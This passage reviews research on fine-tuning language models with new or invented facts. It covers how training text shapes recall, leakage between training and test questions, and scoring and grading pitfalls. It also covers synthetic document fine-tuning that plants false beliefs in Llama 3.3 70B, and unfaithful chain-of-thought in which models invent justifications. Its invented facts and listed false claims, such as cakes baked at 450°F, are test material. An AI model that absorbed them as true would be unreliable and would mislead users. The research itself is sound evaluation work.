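O'Neill and colleagues directly tested how the training text affects a model's use of a fact. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, invent the facts. Most of these, like the one about Zorvathine, conflict with ordinary knowledge. The researchers then taught Qwen3 models one fact at a time, in one of two ways. Repeated training used the same statement in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in a described situation, and contrasts with the common belief.

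The held-out questions were of five types.

| Their name | Question | Right answer | Corresponds to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's phase behavior? | It melts below −10 °C. | Direct |
| Paraphrase | What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C? | It melts. | Paraphrased |
| Application | How should solid Zorvathine be made liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C. | Secondary |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? | No, it would melt. | Secondary, with older knowledge |
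| Counterfactual | How does Zorvathine respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It would melt. | Secondary, against an older belief |

The gap between how often the model stated a fact and how often it answered the question asked was 26 to 28 points after repeated training, but only 3 to 4 after varied training.

On its own, this result could be explained by overlap between the training examples and the harder questions, because the varied examples included the kinds of consequences and contrasts that the harder questions test. A training example about a Zorvathine spoon that melted in a freezer would come close to answering the question about the vessel.

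In the first of two controls, O'Neill and colleagues extended repeated training from 24 steps to 192. The models still did well on recall and paraphrase questions but showed no consistent improvement on the other three types, so too little training was not the problem. In the second control, they trained for 192 steps on 24 different recall and rewording prompts, with no worked applications. Across 32 facts and three training runs, the gap fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Most of the improvement therefore did not require examples of the fact in use. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's findings on reworded biographies.

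The control doesn't remove every answer from the training text. "Cool it below −10 °C" is almost a rewording of the fact, so the application question about Zorvathine would be easy after this training. The vessel question is a better test because a restatement wouldn't mention liquid nitrogen. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a high score, since a model that could neither state nor use the fact would have no gap.

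### What remains after twenty facts

O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model 20 facts in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting on the next fact, then tested it on the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly with repeated training throughout, and 46% with varied training. On a second set of invented facts, it answered 3% and 37% correctly.

One experiment tested whether varied training text makes a model retain a fact more durably. The model was taught one fact and then ten others, with the training text for each stage chosen separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the first fact at the end of training, averaged over 24 such facts.

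| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The text used for the later facts changed the score by almost 38 points, while the text used for the original fact made no clear difference. So a held-out score can depend heavily on training text unrelated to the question. Evaluators should say whether they tested each fact right after training on it or after all training had finished.

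A model that fails every question about a fact may still retain some trace of it. In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition gave no correct answer about an earlier fact after being taught the twentieth fact. Yet the log-probability of the sentence stating the earlier fact stayed well above its original level, keeping a median of 69% of its initial rise. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact taught later. The newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones in the model's answers without erasing them. O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect, because they measured one sentence per fact and didn't show that anyone could recover the answer. As with any trained sentence, a high probability may show only that the model can recite it.

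Training 24 times on one sentence changed the weights more than training on 24 varied examples. Larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so variety may not explain the whole difference in retention. Results may also differ between facts that contradict existing knowledge and facts that only add to it.

The sequence of updates also damaged the model's general abilities. After 20 facts with varied training, its score on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81% to 62%, and its accuracy at using an unfamiliar fact placed in the prompt fell from 83% to 74%. Evaluators who train in many rounds should therefore repeat the fact-in-prompt control on the fine-tuned model. When O'Neill and colleagues put the taught facts back in the prompt, the model answered 77% of the application and composition questions correctly, compared with about 46% when it relied on its weights alone. An evaluator who compared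 that 46% with the original model's score would wrongly attribute some of the general damage to how the model stored the facts.

### Question-answer pairs

When each fact needs 24 examples, developers usually have a language model generate the training text. The form they choose for that text affects which held-out questions are still new to the model being tested.

Zhao and colleagues compared five forms of training text on six kinds of test, using roughly the same amount of text for each fact. Accuracy was generally highest where the test resembled the training text. Question-answer pairs did best or nearly best on every test except reasoning problems. They beat encyclopedia-style articles even at filling in blanks in such articles. Articles did poorly on most tests. In a separate experiment with 259 real Wikipedia articles, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of the questions about new facts.

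Training on worked reasoning problems gave the best results on reasoning tests, but weaker results on direct questions. One training problem asked how many members of parliament a diplomat could hope to meet in four years, and the solution mentioned that an invented High Commissioner had met 107. A model trained on such solutions has been trained to recall facts in the middle of an argument, so a reasoning test is closer to its training than to that of a model trained on plain questions. Both models still scored fairly low on the reasoning tests, so unfamiliar questions alone are unlikely to explain the difficulty.

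Numbers were harder to learn than categories, especially from articles. The models nearly always gave a number of roughly the right size, but it was often wrong, such as 912 donors instead of 578. A model that had learned only Zihipel's approximate weight could still pass a threshold question about it if the threshold were far enough from 189, whatever the form of its training text.

Generated pairs create a further risk when the training and test questions come from the same source. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* split descriptions of events from 2024 into 200-token pieces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two multiple-choice questions about every piece, meant to require several facts. DeepSeek's questions were used for training and GPT-4's for testing. Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek's questions scored 81% to 88%, while the same models trained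 on the raw text scored 32% to 39%.

Using two question writers makes identical wording less likely, but both worked from the same short passage, which contains only a few facts to ask about. The paper reports no check for overlap. The gain may come partly from combining facts, partly from recalling trained answers, and partly from practice with the format, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

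### Rewritten documents

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways to study each document, such as writing a timeline, an analogy or a set of questions, and then apply them to produce new text. In one version, the prompt also described the coming test, and the model made up test questions before proposing ways to study. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about four billion words from each method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about obscure facts from Wikipedia and about companies' financial reports.

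| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Financial reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading with the test described | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

Active Reading's higher scores do not seem to come from stating more of the test answers. Lin and colleagues took 100 of the Wikipedia questions and had a larger Llama model judge whether each generated document contained the answer. Question-answer pairs covered the most answers but led to lower scores. With every method, about 75 generated documents per source were enough to include the answers to most questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that Active Reading works better because its documents repeat one another's phrases less.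 Describing the test in advance raised scores by three points on one question set and lowered them by nearly two on the other, so there is little sign that guessing the questions helped the model.

The same check shows that nearly all the answers were in the training text, as they should be in a test of factual recall. The 66% score therefore measures recall and is not evidence that the model can draw conclusions.

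*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts instead of letting the model choose. The prompts included ones for generating key concepts, case studies, imaginary discussions, the implications of a text, and question-answer pairs involving comparison, evaluation or "what if" scenarios. They were used to generate up to 3,200 new texts for each of 200 Wikipedia passages. Training on these texts raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on questions about the passages from 31.3% to 91.3%. The original model scored 91.4% with the passages in its prompt.

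This is close to perfect by the fact-in-prompt standard. But the answer to each question is a phrase in the original passage, and the thousands of rewritten versions probably repeat it many times. Simple rephrasing reached 86.9% with the same amount of text. On multiple-choice questions about much longer documents, the full method raised a Llama model only from 39% to 57%. The comparison is rough because the models and amounts of text differ, but recalling stated phrases seems to be easier.

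Tang and colleagues also tested the two models on questions that draw on several news articles. The models scored 61% and 73% before training and 87% and 88% after, so guessing or what they already knew could account for much of the final scores.

If a developer used these prompts on a profile of Zihipel, the implications prompt might well produce "Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds". The comparison prompt could produce a comparison of two people described on one page. It is less likely to compare people in separate documents, because each prompt works on one text at a time. Another method, EntiGraph, generates text about how the people and things in a document are related. This helps the model learn, but the text can include the chains of facts that an evaluator wants to hold back.

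Generated text can also teach mistakes. *It's All Training* (2026) warns that EntiGraph can introduce claims not in the source, and that Active Reading has no explicit step for checking facts. If a generated document wrongly gives Zihipel's weight as 198 pounds, a model that learns this figure will get the test question wrong. Tang and colleagues told their generator to keep strictly to the source, which should reduce such errors but can't rule them out.

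### Inferences drawn with the fact in the prompt

Some methods have a model draw conclusions from a fact in its prompt, then train it on those conclusions without the fact. *New News* compared three versions of this method on 75 invented news items. The model wrote paraphrases of each item, implications, or questions that it then answered with the news in its prompt. Training on the questions and answers worked best. On mathematics and coding questions, the larger models trained this way did almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt.

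Paraphrases did little for the 14-billion-parameter model, which seems to contradict O'Neill and colleagues' control, but the two studies used different training text and different tests. The paraphrases in *New News* were replies to general requests about a topic, while O'Neill and colleagues used varied recall prompts as well as rewordings. Many of the *New News* questions also require a calculation or a prediction about code. Practice in answering questions may matter as much as varying how a fact is stated, but neither study separates the two.

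The researchers wrote nearly all the test questions by hand, but this doesn't prevent leakage. One news item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a test question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The model generated 1,024 training conversations about each item. Because the numbers in the question are so small, one of those conversations could easily have included the same calculation.

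A conclusion can also appear in the training text but teach the model very little. When the training conversations in *New News* stated the news before the question and answer, almost all the benefit disappeared, probably because the model could predict the answer from the news a few lines above, so the loss was small and the weights hardly changed. *New News* calls this contextual shadowing. A textbook chapter that defines a term and then applies it may have the same problem. So if an answer appears in the training text, the model could have learned it directly but didn't necessarily do so.

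To test whether added inferences teach a general skill, researchers can write them for only some of the facts. Chaudhry and colleagues did this with two hierarchies of invented words, and the added inferences about one didn't help with the other. Evaluators can do the same on a smaller scale by choosing half the facts at random, generating inferences from those only, and asking secondary questions about both halves.

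### Sorting questions by what the training text states

The usual check for leakage is to search for copied text, but this misses most leakage. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) counted a test question as leaked if it shared a run of 22 to 30 tokens with the training questions. "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" has only about ten tokens, so this method would miss even an exact copy.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often published filtering methods miss training problems that are equivalent to test problems but worded differently. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for such problems and applied the methods to the matching pairs they found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All the methods together removed 11% of the pairs for one set of programming problems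 and 0.6% for another.

It works better to compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) compared every test question with its nearest generated training question this way, and reported that no similarity reached 0.85. However, a cut-off alone can't show whether two questions are duplicates. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, 60% to 85% of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. The scale also varies between embedding models. Two questions about Zihipel with different thresholds may score as almost identical but have opposite answers. A sentence about a ladder may also get a low similarity score with the question it answers.

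For injected facts, evaluators can search for the answer itself and sort the held-out questions into three groups.

| Group | What the training text says | Example for "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | The conclusion, in any wording | "Zihipel was too heavy for the 150-pound ladder." |
| Nearly stated | A different conclusion that leaves only a small step | "Zihipel weighs more than 180 pounds." |
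| Unstated | Only the facts from which the answer follows | "Zihipel weighs 189 pounds." |

Invented names make the training text easy to search, because a search for "Zihipel" finds every passage that names the person. An embedding search can then find passages that refer to the person by a description, such as "Tobameqem's doctor". A language model reads each passage with the question and its right answer, and judges which group the question belongs to. The search must look for the conclusion the answer expresses, because a word like "yes" is useless as a search term. For a comparison or chained question, "unstated" means no passage combines the two facts.

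People should check a sample of the judgements, especially for nearly stated questions. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs they labelled as equivalent or exact copies, but missed 17% to 30% of the pairs that overlapped only partly.

Leaked questions can also raise scores on questions that did not leak. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in a reasoning test, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other. Training on similar problems that weren't duplicates had almost no effect. Their tests covered reasoning and code. Practice on other questions can't teach a model an invented person's weight, but it could teach the model how to answer threshold questions. Evaluators should therefore report how many worked examples of each question type the training text contained.

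Scoring the three groups of questions separately can reverse a comparison between training methods. In the made-up example below, evaluators ask two models the same 100 yes-or-no secondary questions. Model A learned the facts from generated documents that include many of their consequences, and model B learned them only from rewordings of the facts. The questions are grouped according to model A's training text, and all 100 are unstated for model B.

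| Group | Questions | Model A correct | Model B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Nearly stated | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Unstated | 35 | 19 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 77 | 70 |

Model A has the higher total, but it scored 54%, little better than guessing, on the questions its documents didn't answer. Model B scored 69% on the same questions. These questions are unlikely to be harder than the others, because model B scored about the same on all three groups (70%, 72% and 69%). Without model B's results, an evaluator might suspect that the questions were harder, since a generator tends to write down the obvious consequences first.

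## How scores can mislead

The same model can be marked right or wrong on the same question depending only on the scoring method. Suppose a model fine-tuned on Zihipel's weight is asked "Is Zihipel over 150 pounds?" and replies "Zihipel weighs 189 pounds." A program that looks for the word "yes" marks this wrong. A grader that accepts any reply containing the right fact marks it right. A method that ignores the reply and checks whether "yes" was more probable than "no" could give either result.

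### Choosing an answer and producing one

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on text about two groups of celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. The text put the name first for one group and the description first for the other. The researchers then asked each question in two forms, open-ended and multiple choice with four options, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, in percent. The open-ended scores are the average share of the right answer's words that appeared in the reply.

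| Order in training | Question | Open | Four options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | Same order | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name, then description | Reversed | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description, then name | Same order | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description, then name | Reversed | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

In the second row, an evaluator who used only open questions would conclude that the models can't reverse a fact, and one who used only multiple choice would conclude that they can. The results differ because the multiple-choice options show the model four names. It can recall the description that goes with each name, which is the direction it learned, and compare it with the question. The multiple-choice score is therefore good evidence that the model has linked the name with the description, but not that it can produce the name without being shown it.

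The third row is stranger, because the models could answer without options but did little better than guessing when the right answer was listed. Lin and colleagues suggest that models tend to recall facts starting from names. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name at least 70% of the time. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. Training for 20 passes instead of three did not help.

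The options in a multiple-choice question can also give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a test with two options and 41% on another with ten, where guessing would score 50% and 10%. A language model had written many of the wrong options in the second test, and evaluators often use one to write options for questions about invented facts. They can measure how much the options give away by training a small model on the options alone.

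Some evaluators compare the probabilities of several given answers instead of having the model write one. The score then depends heavily on which wrong answers are offered. Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored near zero on reversed celebrity questions, far below chance, because the wrong options included names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence. The right names had appeared only at the beginning, so the model gave them lower probabilities.

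Generating an answer is usually harder than ranking one. When Chaudhry and colleagues required complete lists of answers, ordinary fine-tuning did poorly, even with added inferences in the training data. A list can also score well when the model has failed to make the inference being tested. Suppose a question has four right answers, three stated in training and one that the model must infer. A model that lists only the three stated answers has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, so its F1 score is 0.86. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also reported recall on the held-out answers alone.

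### Supplying part of the right answer

Studies of knowledge editing often report success rates close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from a scoring method that gives the model parts of the right answer.

Teacher forcing, a method normally used in training, can inflate scores when it is used for evaluation. Suppose the right answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola", and each name is one token. The evaluator records the model's most likely first token, adds "Horacio" to the question regardless of what that token was, and records the most likely next token. A model that would have begun with "Carlos" may still get "Coppola" right because it has been given the first name. It then scores 50% for an answer it would not have given on its own. The method also ends the answer at the right length,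 so the model can't make it wrong by continuing.

Yang and colleagues changed these scoring choices separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions from standard question-answering sets. The table shows some of their results as percentages, and each row changes one thing from the row above. WISE is an editing method that stores new facts in an added memory.

| How the answer is produced and scored | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE |
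| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right tokens supplied, score is the share of tokens that match | 100.0 | 98.5 | 90.8 |
| Model writes its own tokens, up to the right length | 100.0 | 96.7 | 76.5 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 100.0 | 95.4 | 70.0 |
| Model continues until it stops by itself | 20.2 | 47.8 | 4.6 |
| A task instruction comes before the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 10.8 |

Letting the model finish its answer lowered the score by far the most here, but the size of each effect depends on the order in which the changes are made. With the task instruction present from the start, supplying the right tokens raised fine-tuning's score by 14 points, and cutting the answer to length raised it by 22.

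The extra text does not always show that a model lacks the fact. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", which contradicts itself. Yang and colleagues list both among the errors that shortened answers conceal, which makes sense for testing whether an edited model is fit to use. Wu and colleagues wanted their grader to accept a right answer that the model repeated without stopping, a sensible choice when the aim is to test whether the model learned the fact.

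Yang and colleagues' headline figure, a fall from about 96% to 38.5%, can also mislead, because the 38.5% is an average over six editing methods on Llama 2. One method scored 1.2%, while fine-tuning did best, at 61.1%.

### Refusals and a preference for "no"

Before fine-tuning, a model may reasonably decline to answer questions about someone it has no information about. GPT-4o first responded to the question about Zihipel's weight that it couldn't find any information. If evaluators count refusals as errors, a model's score can rise just because it learns to answer every time. Suppose it declines 30% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of 35%. After fine-tuning on short, definite answers, it guesses on all of them and scores 50%, even though it hasn't learned any of the facts.

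If refusals are left out of the score, a model can do well by answering only the easiest questions. Evaluators should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

Models that do answer may favour either "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, first with two neutral options such as "valid" and "void", then with a yes-or-no question. In English, every model chose the second option more often when it was "no". The version of GPT-4o that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned chose it 37% of the time with neutral options and 63% of the time with "yes" and "no". Most of the models still favoured "no" when the question began "Do you disagree", so they weren't simply disagreeing. The results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. *RBCorr* (2026) also found a moderate preference for "no" in all the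 models it tested, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some recent models strongly prefer "yes".

Having a model write out its reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 widely used models and one without chat training to reason about 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions and justified it by citing different release dates for the same film. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, with 13.5% of pairs meeting a strict definition of this inconsistency. Allowing the models to answer "N/A" reduced the inconsistency only slightly for most of them.

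A simple safeguard is to calculate accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", then report the lower figure. A model that always answers "no" scores 65% on a set where 65% of the right answers are "no", but its lower figure, the accuracy on "yes" questions, is zero.

### Strict, lenient and mistaken graders

Strict grading accepts only the conclusion that the question asks for, while lenient grading also accepts the bare fact. Either can be useful, but evaluators should compare only scores that were graded the same way. The fact-in-prompt score of 91% that O'Neill and colleagues report comes from lenient grading. Comparing it with a fine-tuned model's strict score would make the fine-tuned model look worse than it is, because the original model, even with the fact in its prompt, probably also misses some answers under strict grading.

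Even under strict grading, a model can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing. Lucky guesses would be rare if the answer also had to include the fact behind the conclusion ("Yes, Zihipel weighs 189 pounds"). However, a model that states the weight before the conclusion is using written reasoning.

A language model that grades replies should have the right answer in its prompt. Chandak and colleagues tested graders on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it compared them with the right ones. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it made the same comparison. Scores on multiple-choice versions of the problems agreed with the program at only 0.26, mostly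 because the tested model chose the right option for problems it could not solve. A grader needs the right answer even more when the facts are invented, because it has no other source for them.

A grader can be too strict or too generous. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that any gaps in the reference answers carry over into the grading. For example, "13 stone 7" is a correct British way to give Zihipel's weight of 189 pounds, but a grader whose reference answer is just "189" might reject it.

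The risk of grading errors depends on the kind of answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a model grader agreed with fixed rules on 99.3% of replies to questions with whole-number answers, although the rules could extract an answer from only 74% of the replies. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used legal questions, human reviewers accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the model grader accepted 62.1%. The grader tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. An evaluator who compared one model's score from this grader with another model's score from human reviewers could mistake the roughly ten-point gap in grading for a difference in knowledge.

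*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) proposes measuring a grader's leniency as the share of its errors that accept a wrong answer. By this measure, the grader in *Beyond Case Law* scores 8% and the one in *KCSAT-ML* scores 73%. The *KCSAT-ML* grader made errors on only 0.7% of replies, so its high score doesn't mean it accepted many wrong answers. Evaluators should therefore report the error rate as well as leniency. They can estimate both by checking a sample of grades by hand.

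### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and test each one. Wu and colleagues tested their models after 1, 10, 20 and 30 passes through the new facts and reported the highest score for each type of question. Because they chose each checkpoint by its score on the test questions, the reported scores are likely too high.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 38% at all four checkpoints. On 150 questions, each measured score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 4 points. If the four errors were independent, the highest score would average about 42%, an inflation of about 4 points. The checkpoints come from a single training run, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the inflation smaller. But the original model's score isn't picked from several checkpoints, so the comparison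 still favours fine-tuning. The problem is worse for the medical and code updates, where Wu and colleagues chose from five checkpoints and had only 50 questions. The same calculation gives an inflation of up to 8 points.

The highest scores for two types of question may also come from different checkpoints. Wu and colleagues found that models could recite most facts after 10 to 20 passes through the training data, while scores on reworded questions kept rising up to 30 passes. The scores in their table may therefore not all come from the same checkpoint.

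To avoid inflating results when selecting a checkpoint, evaluators can choose it using half of the facts and report results on the other half. All the questions about one fact should stay in the same half. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also scores the chosen checkpoint on the half used to select it. The difference between the two scores, averaged over many random splits, estimates how much the selection inflates results.

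### How much of FineTuneBench's failure is poor recall

A model that can't recall Zihipel's weight will do badly on secondary questions even if its reasoning is perfect. Wu and colleagues' published scores allow a rough test of whether this explains their results. Let r be the share of facts that the model recalls when asked in new words, and g the guess rate. A model that always reasons correctly from the facts it recalls, and guesses otherwise, should score

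secondary questions: r + (1 − r)g

comparison questions: r² + (1 − r²)g

The second formula has r² because the model needs two facts. In the table, r is each model's score on paraphrased questions about the fictional people, and g is 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Paraphrased | Secondary, expected | Secondary, actual | Comparison, expected | Comparison, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
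| GPT-4o | 19 | 59.5 | 61 | 51.8 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 67.5 | 54 | 56.1 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89 | 94.5 | 45 | 89.6 | 30 |

GPT-4o recalled only a fifth of the facts and scored 61% on secondary questions. A perfect reasoner with the same recall would have done no better, so the score is no evidence that GPT-4o is bad at drawing conclusions. But GPT-4o had scored 57% before it learned anything about these people, so the test can barely distinguish good reasoning from none when recall is this low.

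GPT-4o mini recalled most of the facts but scored about 50 points below expectation on secondary questions and 60 below on comparisons. The choice of checkpoint can't explain this, because its best secondary score at any checkpoint was 45%. It failed to use the facts in this format, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models often did when they had to answer directly.

These conclusions rest on three assumptions. One is that a model recalls a fact as often when answering a secondary or comparison question as when answering a paraphrased one. This may be false, particularly for comparison questions, because the printed ones use only first names. GPT-4o mini could be failing to recall the weights from first names rather than failing to compare them. But poor recall alone can't explain its score of 45%, because the first formula never gives less than 50% when the guess rate is 50%.

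The formula for comparisons also assumes that recalling one fact is independent of recalling the other. This matters little for GPT-4o mini. Since it recalls 89% of the facts, it must recall both facts for between 78% and 89% of pairs, which gives an expected score between 89% and 94.5%. The one-fact shortcut would also raise the expected score, making the failure look larger.

The weakest assumption is that g is 0.5. Before fine-tuning, all five models scored between 34% and 37% on comparisons, nearly four standard errors below 50%, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why. The models would get such scores if they refused about 30% of the questions and guessed on the rest. They would also get them if they nearly always answered "no" and only about 35% of the right answers were "no". The scores are so close together that the models probably share some tendency, since the scores of five models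 guessing independently would typically span about nine points, not three.

If we set g to each model's score before fine-tuning, one of the results changes. GPT-4o's expected comparison score falls from 52% to 36%, slightly below the 39% it achieved, so it no longer appears to fail. GPT-4o mini's expected score falls only from 90% to 87%, still far above the 30% it achieved.

### Margins of error

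The largest improvement on secondary questions in *FineTuneBench* was GPT-4o mini's rise from 38% to 45%. If we treat the two tests as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.38 × 0.62 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 150] = 0.057

or 5.7 points. The rise of 7 points is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a fifth of the time.

Both tests used the same questions, so their results were not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two results question by question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If the results before and after training had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 4.0 points and the rise would be 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of about two. Wu and colleagues give only the totals,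 so the actual correlation is unknown.

When questions are related, the usual formula understates the standard error. The 150 facts describe only 25 people, and a model that has learned one person's name poorly may miss all six facts about that person. Ten paraphrases of one question are even more closely related. Suppose an evaluator asks ten paraphrased questions about each of 30 facts, and the model gets either all ten or none right for each fact. At a score of 50%, the usual formula for 300 questions gives a standard error of 2.9 points, but there are only 30 independent results, so the correct figure is 9.1 points. In one reading test that Miller examined, allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

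Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole facts. They draw facts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as they started with. They keep all the questions about each fact they draw, calculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. O'Neill and colleagues resampled facts, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with their paraphrases. When several facts describe one person, resampling people is safer.

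### What to report

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what a reader needs. The made-up example below describes a model tested on one secondary question about each of 150 unrelated facts.

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Guess rate | 50%, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers; the original model scored 48% |
| Fact-in-prompt score | 96% |
| Facts recalled in new words | 60 of 150 |
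| Secondary score on recalled facts | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Interval, from resampling facts | 82% to 98% |
| Secondary score on all facts | 99 of 150, or 66% |
| Written reasoning | Off, with replies limited to one word |

The model's main weakness is recall, but a reader could take the 66% to mean that it is bad at drawing conclusions. On facts it recalls, it does almost as well as the original model does with the fact in its prompt. Reporting the 90% alone would also mislead readers, because the model could recall only 40% of what it was taught.

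If a model reasons in writing before it answers, a report of its scores should also give the length limit for that reasoning, which can change how often the model declines to answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined some questions for lack of information when it had 1,024 tokens for reasoning, but made up reasons to answer "yes" or "no" when it had 64,000.

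## Tests beyond short questions: tasks, challenges and internal signals

A model can answer every short question about Zihipel's weight correctly and still ignore the weight in a task that depends on it. Suppose someone asks the model to plan a trip for Zihipel and Tobameqem in a canoe that carries 330 pounds. Together they weigh 349 pounds, but nobody has asked what either of them weighs, so the model has to notice that the fact is relevant. Short questions also don't show whether the model would stand by the fact if someone disputed it, or whether it treats the fact as true or only as the expected reply.

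Direct questions can miss large differences in how often models use a claim they were trained on. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 texts about a false claim and varied only the number of different prompts used to generate the texts. The least varied set consisted of paraphrases of a single description. Greater variety made little difference to how often the models endorsed the claim when asked about it directly, but it greatly increased how often they used the claim when reasoning about related subjects.

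### Twenty-four false claims

In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of putting 24 false claims, at four levels of plausibility, into Llama 3.3 70B. A false claim has a true counterpart that the model may revert to, so the model's answers show which version it is using.

| Level | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. (The usual temperature is 350°F.) |
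| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks. |
| Event before the end of the training data | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution. (They voted not to.) |
| Event after the end of the training data | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days. |

The original model already leaned towards many claims in the last group. The real events were surprising, so versions in which they never happened seemed more likely. High scores on these claims are therefore weak evidence that a method works.

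Each claim came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The cake description also recommended frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The three methods used this description differently:

- **Prompting.** Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts arguing for the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** They split the description into single-sentence facts and changed the model's weights with AlphaEdit.
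- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model listed types of document, thought up specific documents of each type, wrote them, and then criticised and revised them. The 40,000 documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

Fine-tuning on the synthetic documents alone made the model bring up the claim where it didn't belong. A model taught a false history of the drug Relyvrio could mention it when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting every synthetic document with a fixed marker excluded from the loss. This taught the model to raise the subject mainly after the marker.

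A claim's plausibility strongly affected the results. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this probability predicted how well synthetic documents would work, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests. The model's rating of how plausible each claim sounded predicted this much less well. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference. A warning at the top of every document that its contents were false reduced the documents' effect only for the egregious claims.

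### Tasks, consequences and estimates

The table shows how the main tests apply to the cake claim.

| Test | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Practical task | The model writes code for a smart oven. |
| Causal consequence | It answers a question about heat safety in commercial bakeries. |
| Rough estimate | It estimates a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and so on how hot they run. |
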